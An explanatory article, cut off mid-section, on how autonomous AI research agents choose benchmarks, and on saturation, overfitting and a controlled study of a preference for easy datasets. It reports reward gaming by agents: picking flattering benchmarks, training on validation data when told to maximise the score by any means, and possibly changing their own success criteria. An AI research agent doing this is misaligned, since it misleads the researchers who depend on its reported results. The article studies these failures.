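# Benchmark chasing by autonomous AI research agents

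## How research agents come to choose what they measure

Benchmark chasing means picking a test because it makes a good result easy to show, regardless of what that result would teach. AI research agents are systems built on large language models that plan a study, write and run the code, and write up the findings with little or no human help. Most of them do research on machine learning, because those experiments run entirely on a computer. If a person gives an agent only a broad topic, rather than a specific question and test, the agent also chooses how others will judge its work, and it may choose a test that is easy or well worn.

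*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), applies the term to any language-model system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The systems described below go further and cover the whole process from idea to paper.

### The parts of a benchmark

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests research agents with an invented task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a string of symbols that each have a shape and a colour, and a hidden rule labels the string "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. A program has to learn from labelled strings how to label new ones.

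The dataset is the collection of labelled strings. One version has 3,500 strings, half of them labelled "accept", split into three parts. The program learns from 2,000 training strings, and the researcher compares variants of the program on 500 validation strings. The remaining 1,000 are the test set, which the researcher should use only once, to score the finished method. Otherwise, a good score may be luck. If a hundred programs label the test strings by coin flip, the best of them will score about 54%, and a reader who sees only that score will think the program has learned a little.

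A metric turns the answers into a score. The obvious one is accuracy, the share of strings with the right label. Luo and colleagues also defined a shape-weighted accuracy, which weights each string by its number of distinct shapes. Suppose one string has four distinct shapes and another has one. A program that labels only the first correctly has an accuracy of 50% but a shape-weighted accuracy of 4/(4+1), or 80%.

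A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule. The baseline is the existing method against which a researcher compares a new one. The state of the art (SOTA) is the best score reported so far, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of scores. If the baseline gets 80% of the test items right, there are 20 percentage points of headroom. At 99% there is hardly any, and the benchmark is close to saturated, meaning that the best methods score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. A project's target is the benchmark and metric on which it aims to show a result.

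### Who supplies the data

The AI Scientist (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a project of the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, was the first system to carry out the whole research process in machine learning. It gave its agent almost no choice of data, because every run started from one of three code templates that people had written. One template trained a generator of simple two-dimensional shapes, another trained a small language model, and the third studied "grokking", in which a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The agent proposed ideas, scored each for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, and then edited the template's code to test them. It could add its own metrics, and often did.

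One of the resulting papers tested a new generator on four toy datasets of points in the plane, one of them shaped like a dinosaur. The system's automated reviewer listed the narrow range of data among the paper's weaknesses. Lu and colleagues replied that they had "externally constrained" the system to those datasets, and that it could not download richer ones. The designers chose the toy datasets in the 2024 papers, so those datasets don't show what the agent would have chosen.

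Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) dropped the templates in *The AI Scientist-v2*. The agent begins with something like the abstract of a grant proposal, searches the literature to see whether the idea is new, and writes its code from scratch. They prompt it to use datasets from the Hugging Face Hub whenever possible. The Hub is a public repository where one line of code fetches a dataset, often already split into training, validation and test parts. Yamada and colleagues concede that this is somewhat ad hoc, since not every dataset there can be loaded this way. It probably also biases the agent toward well-packaged datasets, because awkward ones take hours of debugging.

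*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same project, covers both the template version and the free one. In the free version, the user names the subfield, and the prompt lists ten example datasets, which people can change. A popular dataset may therefore appear in a generated paper because the model tends to choose it or because the prompt listed it.

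*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps scientists carry out research ideas they already have. Language-model agents called "PhD" and "Postdoc" read the literature and agree on a plan, including which models and datasets to use, and an "ML Engineer" agent prepares the data, with a search tool for Hugging Face. How much choice the agents have depends on the wording of the research question. One question in the evaluation specified the benchmark: whether language models do better on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, when told to perform differential diagnosis. Another was whether models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice benchmarks. It didn't specify which benchmarks, and one of the resulting papers used RACE, a reading-comprehension test.

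FARS, short for Fully Automated Research System, has the widest freedom of the group. Tang, Sun and colleagues (*FARS*, 2026) gave it nine starting topics, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, and let it go beyond them. The system wrote its own hypotheses and chose its own baselines and benchmarks. Its first public run, which began on 12 February 2026 according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), lasted 417 hours and produced 166 papers. But people set limits here too. Every project had to stay within AI, need no human annotation and fit a fixed compute budget, which excludes any benchmark that relies on fresh human judgements or very long training. The designers also kept common datasets on shared storage to save downloads, which makes those datasets more convenient to use than others.

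### Where the choice sets

Luo and colleagues describe a workflow that most of these systems share, in which the agent forms a hypothesis, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. Explaining the choice of benchmark means distinguishing two further steps: planning experiments based on the idea, and selecting which results go into the paper. The benchmark is usually chosen as part of the idea or the plan, and it mostly stays the same after that.

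The AI Scientist-v2 is prompted to name a benchmark in its "idea file", a written proposal that outlines the experiments. Luo and colleagues found that the methods in the finished papers generally followed this file. Some idea files named no benchmark, and the system then chose one during the experiments. They found that Agent Laboratory made the choice just after data preparation and, in a pilot study, never changed it afterwards. This may be partly because a language model gives each program a mark between 0 and 1 for how closely the code and its output match the plan, so a program that switched to a harder dataset halfway would presumably lose marks.

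FARS is the strictest about fixing its experimental plan in advance. Each proposal includes an experimental design and success criteria, and must pass an automated quality check. A planning agent then turns the proposal into what Tang and colleagues call an experiment contract, a machine-readable list of steps. The agent must set up the software, run the baselines and then run the main experiments, and it can do further analysis only after a check on whether the method worked. A separate review agent compares each execution plan with the proposal. Tang and colleagues made the process strict because an agent that both runs and reports its experiments could quietly change its own success criteria. The contract guards against this, but it doesn't correct a poor choice of benchmark in the proposal.

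The template-free version of The AI Scientist has more freedom to choose its datasets. Its experiments pass through four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main study, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. The tuning stage ends only once the code has run on at least two datasets. In an example run that Lu and colleagues published in 2026, the agent began with colour-tinted images of handwritten digits and later added CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. But neither addition came from Hugging Face, which suggests that people had downloaded them and put instructions for using them in the prompt.

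Agents can also choose what they measure indirectly, when they select which experiments to continue. At the end of each stage in The AI Scientist-v2, a language model picks the best experiment so far, and the next stage starts from it. Within a stage, the search favours branches based on their scores, how their training went and the quality of their plots. If two branches use different datasets, the one with better-looking numbers is more likely to be kept, along with its dataset.

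The data are settled by the time an agent writes its paper, and whether review can still change them depends on the system's design. In Agent Laboratory, three reviewer agents score the draft, and the PhD agent may then send the project back as far as planning. FARS puts a review before the experiments, when it is still easy to change the benchmark. The first AI Scientist reviews the finished paper, and its design allows the review scores to inform the next round of ideas, so self-review could shape later choices of topic and metric. In their 2024 experiments, however, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for the reviews, to save time.

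### Assigned and chosen targets

A typical instruction to a research agent, in an example from Luo and colleagues, is to maximise accuracy on all 500 test questions of MATH500, a benchmark of mathematics problems. This is an assigned target, meaning that people fixed it before the agent started. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys tests of research agents and finds that most recent work asks agents to improve a fixed, narrow metric. In MLE-Bench, agents attempt 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. In PostTrainBench, they train small language models to score well on question-answering tests. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, they repeatedly edit the training code of a small model to improve one number.

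Tests that assign an agent a benchmark are attractive because a program can check the result cheaply and the same way every time. But a high score is evidence that the agent can reach a given target, not of which target it would have picked. Cheating on an assigned benchmark is a different fault from choosing targets badly.

Some studies assign part of the work and let the agent choose the rest. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 in model credits. The agent chose the data and experiments. Luo and colleagues also assigned the task and let the agent pick four datasets from a list of twenty. Results from one arrangement may not apply to another. For example, an agent that picks badly from a list of code names might do better or worse with a literature search.

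### What would count as benchmark chasing

An agent chases a benchmark when it has a choice of what to measure, chooses a measure because a good result on it is easy to show, and gets a result from which little can be learned. All three conditions must hold. Benchmark chasing is separate from cheating, since an agent can do it with honest code and correct numbers throughout.

Evidence that an agent had a choice of benchmark has to come from the prompt, the starting code and the logs. They must show that the agent could have used other suitable benchmarks with the data and compute available to it. The finished paper is rarely enough, because a system restricted to a template and a system free to choose can report results on the same toy dataset. The logs are often missing. Of 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random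 seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

The reason for an agent's choice is harder to establish. An agent chooses a dataset for ease if the prospect of a good result made the choice more likely, whether or not the agent wants to look good. A single run cannot show this, because easy datasets also tend to be famous, small, neatly packaged and near the top of the list, and any of those traits could explain the choice. The agent's written justification is weak evidence, because a model can produce a respectable reason for almost any dataset. An experiment would settle the matter by running the same agent many times, changing only the signs of ease, such as the reported SOTA scores, to see whether its choices change. Luo and colleagues ran such an experiment on two 2025 systems, and it is so far the only controlled study that directly addresses the question.

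A "good result" can mean a high score or a large improvement over the state of the art (SOTA). On a benchmark where the SOTA is 95%, a new method will probably score high but can gain at most five points. On one where the SOTA is 60%, it will probably score lower but can gain up to forty. An agent that prefers high scores would pick the first benchmark and an agent that prefers large improvements would pick the second, so evidence of one preference is not evidence of the other.

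How much a result teaches depends on the question the benchmark is used to answer, so even an easy or artificial dataset can be informative. The symbol strings of Luo and colleagues are highly artificial, but they are informative because the experimenters knew the hidden rule and could set the difficulty. An old and popular benchmark may be the only one on which earlier methods have comparable scores. Better evidence of whether a result teaches little would come from running the same method on harder or fresher data to see whether the gain survives, or from asking specialists what they would now do differently because of the result.

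## When a higher score on a benchmark says little

A benchmark can be saturated, overused, easy or popular without being any of the other three, but people who criticise a choice of benchmark often use these words interchangeably.

Saturation depends only on how the best models score. If the five best models each solved 29 or 30 of the 30 problems on a new olympiad paper, the paper would be saturated on its first day, even though nearly every human would fail it.

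A benchmark is overused when its test set has guided so many choices that high scores may partly reflect fitting to that test set. A benchmark can be overused even while scores on it are still low. ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, has a private test of 100 tasks that participants never see. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that participants had received about 10,000 scores on those tasks by 2024. Participants can learn a little about the hidden answers from each score.

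A benchmark is easy when a simple method already does well on it. Even a new benchmark that is neither popular nor overused can be easy. For example, if the hidden rule for Luo and colleagues' symbol strings were "accept any string with a red symbol in it", strong models would saturate the benchmark as soon as anyone tried them on it.

A benchmark's popularity only means that many researchers use it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, quickly became popular while it was still hard and the leading models' scores were far apart.

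MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ended up with all four properties. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) recounts how researchers came to see it as overused and too easy, which led to a replacement with pictures of clothing.

We can learn only so much from a gain on an easy benchmark, because most methods already get most of the items right. If the benchmark is saturated, the gain may be noise. A benchmark's popularity does no harm by itself, but if the benchmark is overused, the gain may disappear on new data.

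### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, express saturation as a number between 0 and 1. They take the top five scores on a leaderboard and compare the gap between first and fifth with the noise. The noise comes from the limited number of questions: a model that gets 95% on one set might get 94% or 96% on another set of the same kind. The standard error measures this spread. For a score s between 0 and 1, they estimate it as

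SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

where n_eff is the effective test size. For the gap between the top score s₁ and the fifth score s₅, the squared errors add up:

SE_gap = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised score range, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap. The saturation index is S = exp(−R²). If all five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. If the gap is one standard error, S is 0.37, and if it is two, S is 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues sort S into five bands: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

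Akhtar and colleagues calculate the effective test size in an unusual way. The textbook formula would use n, the number of questions, but they raise n to a power, by default 0.5, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as having about 32. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the raw number the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated.

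Suppose the top model scores 97% and the fifth 95% on a test of 1,000 questions. With the default exponent, SE_gap is √((0.0291 + 0.0475) / 31.6), or 4.9 percentage points. The two-point gap is then 0.41 standard errors wide, and S is about 0.85, which is high. With the same scores and questions but an exponent of 1, SE_gap shrinks to 0.88 points, the gap is 2.3 standard errors wide, and S is about 0.005, which is very low.

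With an exponent of 1, R is close to an ordinary significance test. A value of 2.3 is above the usual 95% threshold of 1.96, so the first and fifth models probably differ. The real noise is probably smaller than estimated, because all the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. With an exponent of 0.5, the index ranks benchmarks of very different sizes by how tightly their top scores cluster. A high value doesn't show that the top models are statistically indistinguishable.

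The table gives the published values for four benchmarks, along with what the same formula yields with an exponent of 1.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S, exponent 0.5 | S, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.85 (high) | 0.005 (very low) |
| MATH500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
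| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

LiveBench, a regularly refreshed mix of tasks, is the only benchmark whose value stays high. MATH500 drops to "low", although its five best models are within five questions of each other. That gap is 1.4 standard errors, which would fail the usual significance test, so a "low" value doesn't guarantee that a benchmark separates the models.

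Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affect the results. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 1 left the order of their 60 benchmarks largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. With an exponent of 0, which ignores test size, the correlation was 0.88 and 23.3% stayed. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, the correlation was 0.92 and 48.3% stayed. They report that most moves were between neighbouring bands. The order is fairly robust, but the label "saturated" means little without the exponent, the number of questions and the actual scores.

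### Stuck below the ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near its ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but well short of the ceiling, they call it stagnated. Their index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. LiveBench, for example, scores 0.99 on this index, although its best models score only about 79% on the benchmark.

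In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to different types of task. The mathematics benchmarks with high S all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of them still had high S. Majumdar's explanation is that good writing depends partly on taste, so no model can match the expected answer every time.

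Faulty scoring can also make a higher score less informative. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the most frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had checks that rejected correct solutions.

A research agent has almost no room to improve on a saturated mathematics test. On a benchmark where scores have stagnated, a method that added ten points would be a real discovery, unless the missing points are out of reach because the answers are a matter of taste or the labels are wrong. Someone has to read the failed items to find out, because the leaderboard shows the same cluster of scores whether or not the points are within reach.

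### What goes with saturation

The study covers 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, most of them from evaluation reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. With the default settings, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. A larger exponent can only lower S, so the figure of "nearly half" would shrink with an exponent of 1.

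Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but in a regression with many factors, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The effect of test size is partly built in, because more questions reduce the standard error and therefore S. The figure for young benchmarks may matter more to someone choosing one, because it shows that a recent release date is weak protection against saturation.

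Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more citations had higher S on average, but the association was weak and not significant after they accounted for the benchmarks' age (a correlation of 0.22, p = 0.12).

They also found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public test data and those with hidden test data, and concluded that hiding the data doesn't prevent saturation by itself. That is plausible, because models can still get better even when they can't memorise the answers. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden tests, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit.

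Expert-written benchmarks looked more durable than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and some, including ARC, remained unsaturated after years of use. This evidence is only suggestive because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older overall, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of age from that of authorship.

### Saturated for whom?

All of these values depend on which models are on the leaderboard. The study compared frontier models, but research agents often work with much smaller ones, as in The AI Scientist's templates and Karpathy's Autoresearch. A benchmark that frontier models have saturated may still separate smaller models well.

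CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, on which large pretrained image models score above 99%. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) trained eight older and smaller network designs on it from scratch, thirty times each with different data splits. Their average scores ranged from 92.3% to 95.4%, and a given design's score typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so CIFAR-10 easily separates the best of these designs from the worst. But three designs in the middle averaged between 93.6% and 93.7%, which is too close to rank them with confidence from a single run of each.

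An agent could reasonably use CIFAR-10 to test a new training method that it expects to raise a small network's accuracy by a full percentage point. If it expects a gain of a tenth of a point, it will need many repeated runs or another dataset. CIFAR-10 is close to useless for showing that a large pretrained model has become better at recognising objects.

Toy datasets can leave plenty of room for improvement too. Fregonara and colleagues also tested their eight simple networks on MNIST-1D, a small synthetic dataset modeled on MNIST and made for controlled experiments. The networks scored between 54% and 65%.

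### The human record, 2015 to 2020

Human researchers were concentrating on a few datasets well before research agents existed. Koch and colleagues studied 26,691 papers on 133 machine learning tasks, using data from the website Papers With Code. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they found that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. By 2020 the median was 0.60. The rise was smaller in language processing than in the field as a whole.

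Researchers have strong incentives to use well-known benchmarks, because these make results look legitimate and building a new benchmark is slow and brings little credit. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" in machine learning that a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark.

When many people use the same test set, each new method builds on the scores of earlier ones. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and in theory it can inflate scores much more than picking the best of many noisy runs. The best of the hundred coin-flipping programs scored about 54%. Someone who sees all hundred scores can reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote on each string. The vote will get about 60% of the test strings right, and with 400 programs about 69%. On new strings it will still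 be right only half the time, because all its apparent skill comes from information leaked through the scores.

In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder, in which the leaderboard updates its published score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. The coin-flip trick then fails because most of the programs get no new information. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that a Ladder needs a test set only about as large as if nobody had adapted to earlier scores. Blum and Hardt also suggested that researchers follow something like a Ladder without meaning to, since they mostly respond to convincing improvements over the previous best.

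In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, according to Fregonara and colleagues, but the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. This is reassuring, because if researchers had merely fitted the old tests, later models should have lost their lead. The drop more likely happened because the new pictures were slightly harder or different in kind.

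The other check used Kaggle, where competitors see a public ranking during a contest, and a separate test set, used once, determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. A 2025 position paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, drew on both studies to argue that reusing test sets had not been the field's main problem.

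Model rankings seem to hold even when the data changes a lot. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs from scratch on ImageNot, and they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

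An old benchmark can therefore be poor evidence that a model is 95% accurate but still decent evidence that one model beats another. Most research agents' papers make comparative claims, which is a point in favour of well-worn benchmarks. However, the evidence for this covers differences large enough to stand out from noise, so it doesn't support claims based on a lead of a tenth of a point.

### What recent work changes

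Fregonara and colleagues measured how much tuning on the test set, which textbooks warn against, raises reported scores. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, with thirty random settings of the training options in each run, and compared the setting that did best on the validation data with the one that did best on the test data. On CIFAR-10, choosing by the test data raised the reported score by only 0.08 to 0.18 points. In 48% of the runs there was no gain, nearly always because both methods picked the same setting. The rankings barely changed on any of the five benchmarks.

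A higher score can mislead when models are not tuned on the same data. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, a small DeBERTa language model scored 86.2% and RoBERTa scored 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data. Tuning RoBERTa on the test data instead raised its score to 87.1%, clearly ahead of DeBERTa. An agent that tunes its own method on the test set, but copies the baseline's score from a paper that tuned on validation data, can report a lead of that size without having a better method.

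Fregonara and colleagues also point out that random search is a weak test of adaptive reuse, because each trial ignores the results of earlier ones. Research agents, by contrast, attempt the same task tens or hundreds of times and use each score to decide what to try next, according to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026).

Bertran, Roth and Wu studied that kind of loop in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). Agents running Claude Opus improved models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds. After each attempt, the agents saw only the validation score, while the experimenters kept a further set of data hidden. Scores on the validation and hidden data rose together on all eight datasets, with no sign of overfitting.

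The agents then received even less information, a single bit after each attempt indicating whether the model had beaten the best so far. They did as well as before, or slightly better. This version of the Ladder has a guarantee based on the number of possible feedback patterns. If an agent makes 50 attempts and improves at most seven times, there are only about 14 million possible patterns leading up to the seventh improvement. The agent can't have tailored its model to the validation data in more ways than that. With 5,000 validation examples, this limit keeps the seventh model's score within 4.7 points of its true value with 95% confidence. The observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

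Bertran and colleagues think overfitting is rare because good methods can be described briefly. A fresh agent given only the training data and a 32-token summary of the strategy matched or came close to the original result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The coin-flip trick can't be summarised that briefly because it depends on a long list of lucky answers.

The same agents overfitted badly when they could open the validation data and had instructions to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

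Less extreme set-ups also give agents more than a score. *MAGNET* (2026) describes an automated research loop that uses one evaluation set to study errors, select models and decide when to stop, and it acknowledges the risk of overfitting. Instructions can help, as *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) found in twelve unattended runs on recordings of Quran recitation. The agents stopped memorising the answers outright after they were told, in a single paragraph, that hidden data would also count.

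### When agents multiply the attempts

One agent making a few hundred attempts with limited feedback seems to do little damage to a benchmark, but the risk is greater when thousands of agents share the same public test sets. Many participants together produced ARC's 10,000 scores by 2024. A hundred agents making a hundred attempts each would produce as many in one batch.

More attempts at a benchmark don't always lead to more overfitting. One explanation for why human researchers have overfit benchmarks less than expected is that models trained on the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer distinct guesses. Agents built on the same language model may well propose similar methods, which would further limit overfitting but also make the research more repetitive.

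The protection is weaker when agents see detailed feedback. Allouah and Duchi show that Blum and Hardt's argument depends on having one overall score. With several tasks or metrics, a submission can be the best in many ways, so a lot more submissions reveal something new. In the worst case, the test size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts for a small, fixed number of criteria, but with the square root when there are enough criteria. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

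One attack on leaderboards submits thousands of random "routers", which send each question to one of two models, and then combines them by vote into a final router. In trials on four collections of language-model tests, the final router was often a false winner, coming first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. This happened in 49% of trials on average when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. The average was 95% when the leaderboard also revealed each router's task-by-task scores, unless an earlier router had done at least as well on every task. On HELM Lite, one of the four collections, the rate rose from under 1% to 99%.

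This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But an agent that works from a table of results by task already gets the detailed kind of feedback, and if it only changes prompts, it can easily make thousands of attempts.

Language models may also have seen the test questions in their training data, a problem that the 2019 studies of image models hardly had to consider. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, gives the example of GPT-4, which regularly solved easy programming puzzles posted on the website Codeforces before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones posted later. Training data can raise a research agent's scores in two ways: the model it is testing may have memorized the answers, and the agent itself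 may have learned which methods did well on a famous dataset. Bertran and colleagues saw little sign of this in their experiments, but they note that only data newer than the model would settle the question.

None of these 2026 studies measures the combined effect of many agents on a shared test set. Fregonara and colleagues measured one search at a time, and Bertran and colleagues studied individual agents with a private hidden set. The combined effect will depend partly on whether agents spread across many benchmarks or crowd onto a few, as human researchers have.

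## A controlled test of whether agents prefer easy benchmarks

If agents mostly choose a few real benchmarks such as MNIST, their choices alone won't show whether they chose them for being easy or for being well known. To avoid this problem, Luo and colleagues invented a task that had never been used before and asked two 2025 systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, to choose among twenty versions of it.

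### Twenty versions of one puzzle

The task is Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, which uses the symbol strings described earlier. Each symbol is a triangle, square, circle or diamond in red, green, blue or yellow. The hidden rule combines several conditions, and a string is labelled "accept" only if it meets all of them. A condition can concern how often a shape appears, which colour is in a given position, whether a count is odd or even, or which of two symbols comes first.

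Take this string of six symbols:

red triangle, blue square, green triangle, red circle, yellow triangle, blue square

Suppose the rule requires exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The string meets all three conditions, so its label is "accept". If the circle were green, the label would be "reject", even with the other five symbols unchanged.

The task gets harder when the rule has more conditions, there are more kinds of symbol, or the strings are longer. Luo and colleagues built twenty datasets of increasing difficulty, each raising exactly one of these factors over the previous dataset and lowering none. They grouped the datasets into five tiers, from easy to extreme. The datasets were otherwise alike, with the same sizes, label balance and metric.

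The agents saw none of this. The experimenters named each dataset with a random five-letter code, such as SFRFG, and changed the order of the list with every run. They put a made-up SOTA accuracy next to each code, with higher values for easier datasets. The agent had to design an algorithm and pick four of the twenty datasets to test it on. In a second condition, the experimenters removed the SOTA scores and changed nothing else.

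The experimenters ran each system 1,000 times in each condition. This was feasible because both systems choose their data early, so they could stop each run before training began. They stopped The AI Scientist-v2 once it had written its idea file and Agent Laboratory once it had prepared its data.

### What The AI Scientist-v2 chose

The AI Scientist-v2 leaned heavily towards the easy datasets when it could see the scores.

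| Tier | Share of choices, SOTA scores shown | Share of choices, SOTA scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

An even choice would put 20% of the agent's picks in each tier. The shares were close to that when the scores were hidden, but this doesn't show that the agent was impartial, because it had only code names to go on. When the scores were shown, nearly half of its picks came from the easy tier.

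Luo and colleagues used a chi-squared test to measure how far the counts in each column were from an even split across the five tiers. For each tier, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. It then adds the five results. The scores-shown column covers 350 ideas, so an even split would put 70 in each tier. The easy tier received 47.1%, or about 165 ideas, so it alone contributes (165 − 70)²/70, or about 129, to the total of 167.6. If the agent were equally likely to choose each tier, a total at least that large would occur less than once in 10³⁰ repetitions. With the scores hidden, the total was 4.82. Under the same assumption, a total at least that large would occur about 31% of the time.

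The chi-squared statistic grows with sample size, so even a trivial preference can produce a large value if there are enough ideas. Cramér's V corrects for this. With five tiers and n ideas, it equals √(χ²/(4n)) and ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 if every pick falls in the same tier. It was 0.35 with the scores shown and 0.06 with them hidden.

The percentages in these tests are probably shares of all the datasets that the ideas named, up to four per idea, because no whole number of ideas out of 350 comes to 16.4%. If so, the first result is even harder to explain by chance than the test suggests, and the second may not be chance either. If each of the 308 ideas behind the scores-hidden column named four datasets, chi-squared would be about 18, which chance would produce roughly once in 800 trials. But the slight tilt in that column is towards the extreme tier, so it can't explain the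 shift to easy datasets.

### Why high scores might attract an agent

The scores caused the shift, since nothing else differed between the two conditions. It's harder to say why the agent followed them.

The prompt may partly explain the agent's choices. The agent had to justify them by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which is close to a request for flattering ones. But it also had to improve on the SOTA score for each dataset, and its overall aim was an algorithm that generalises across string lengths, vocabularies and rules, which calls for benchmarks of varied difficulty. The instruction to beat the SOTA favours harder benchmarks, where scores have more room to improve. An agent seeking the largest possible improvement would have chosen those, so the agent's choices are evidence that it was attracted to high scores and some evidence that it was not attracted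 to large gains.

The extreme tier doesn't quite fit either, since it drew 15.9% of the choices, more than the standard or hard tiers. Many ideas may have combined a few easy datasets with one very difficult one to show range, or a minority may have relied on the hardest datasets. The published shares are consistent with both explanations.

A more innocent explanation is that the agent took a high SOTA score as a sign of a good dataset. Random guessing scores 50% on these datasets. A best known result of 60% could mean that the rule is hard to learn or that many of the labels are wrong, so a careful researcher could reasonably avoid that dataset. A score in the high nineties suggests an established dataset that people have worked on for years. An agent that reasons this way would choose the same four datasets as one that wants an easy win. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter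 could guarantee that all the labels are correct, or list each dataset's age and number of users and vary these independently of the score.

The SOTA score was also the only information the agent had about each dataset. Someone choosing among real datasets would look at where the data came from, what earlier papers used and whether the examples resemble the problem at hand. The literature search that Yamada and colleagues built into The AI Scientist-v2 would find nothing useful about SFRFG. An agent probably gives a cue more weight when it has no others, so 47.1% may overstate how much high scores influence dataset choice in ordinary use.

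Most ideas named no benchmark, although the prompt asked for four. Only 350 of the 1,000 ideas named any when the scores were shown, and 308 did when they were hidden. The preference was measured only in those 350 ideas. If the other 650 had later chosen evenly, the easy tier's share over all 1,000 would have been about 30%, still above an even share of 20% but much less striking. Some of the 650 might have used none of the twenty benchmarks, because the system occasionally made up a dataset when its idea file didn't name one.

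The experimenters also didn't run the experiments that these ideas proposed. Finished papers from The AI Scientist-v2 mostly follow the idea file, so the agent would probably have kept its chosen datasets, but the study didn't measure whether ideas with easy datasets led to better reported results. Because the agent chose before it had any results of its own, the experiment can't show whether it would drop a dataset on which its method did badly.

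The models are now old. Luo and colleagues kept each system's default models, except that in The AI Scientist-v2 they replaced the code-writing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic was retiring, with OpenAI's o3-mini. A separate step generates the ideas, and the example command for it in *AI Scientist-v2*, a walkthrough of the software, uses a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. If Luo and colleagues used that version too, the preference for easy datasets came from a model more than two years old.

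### The first four on the list

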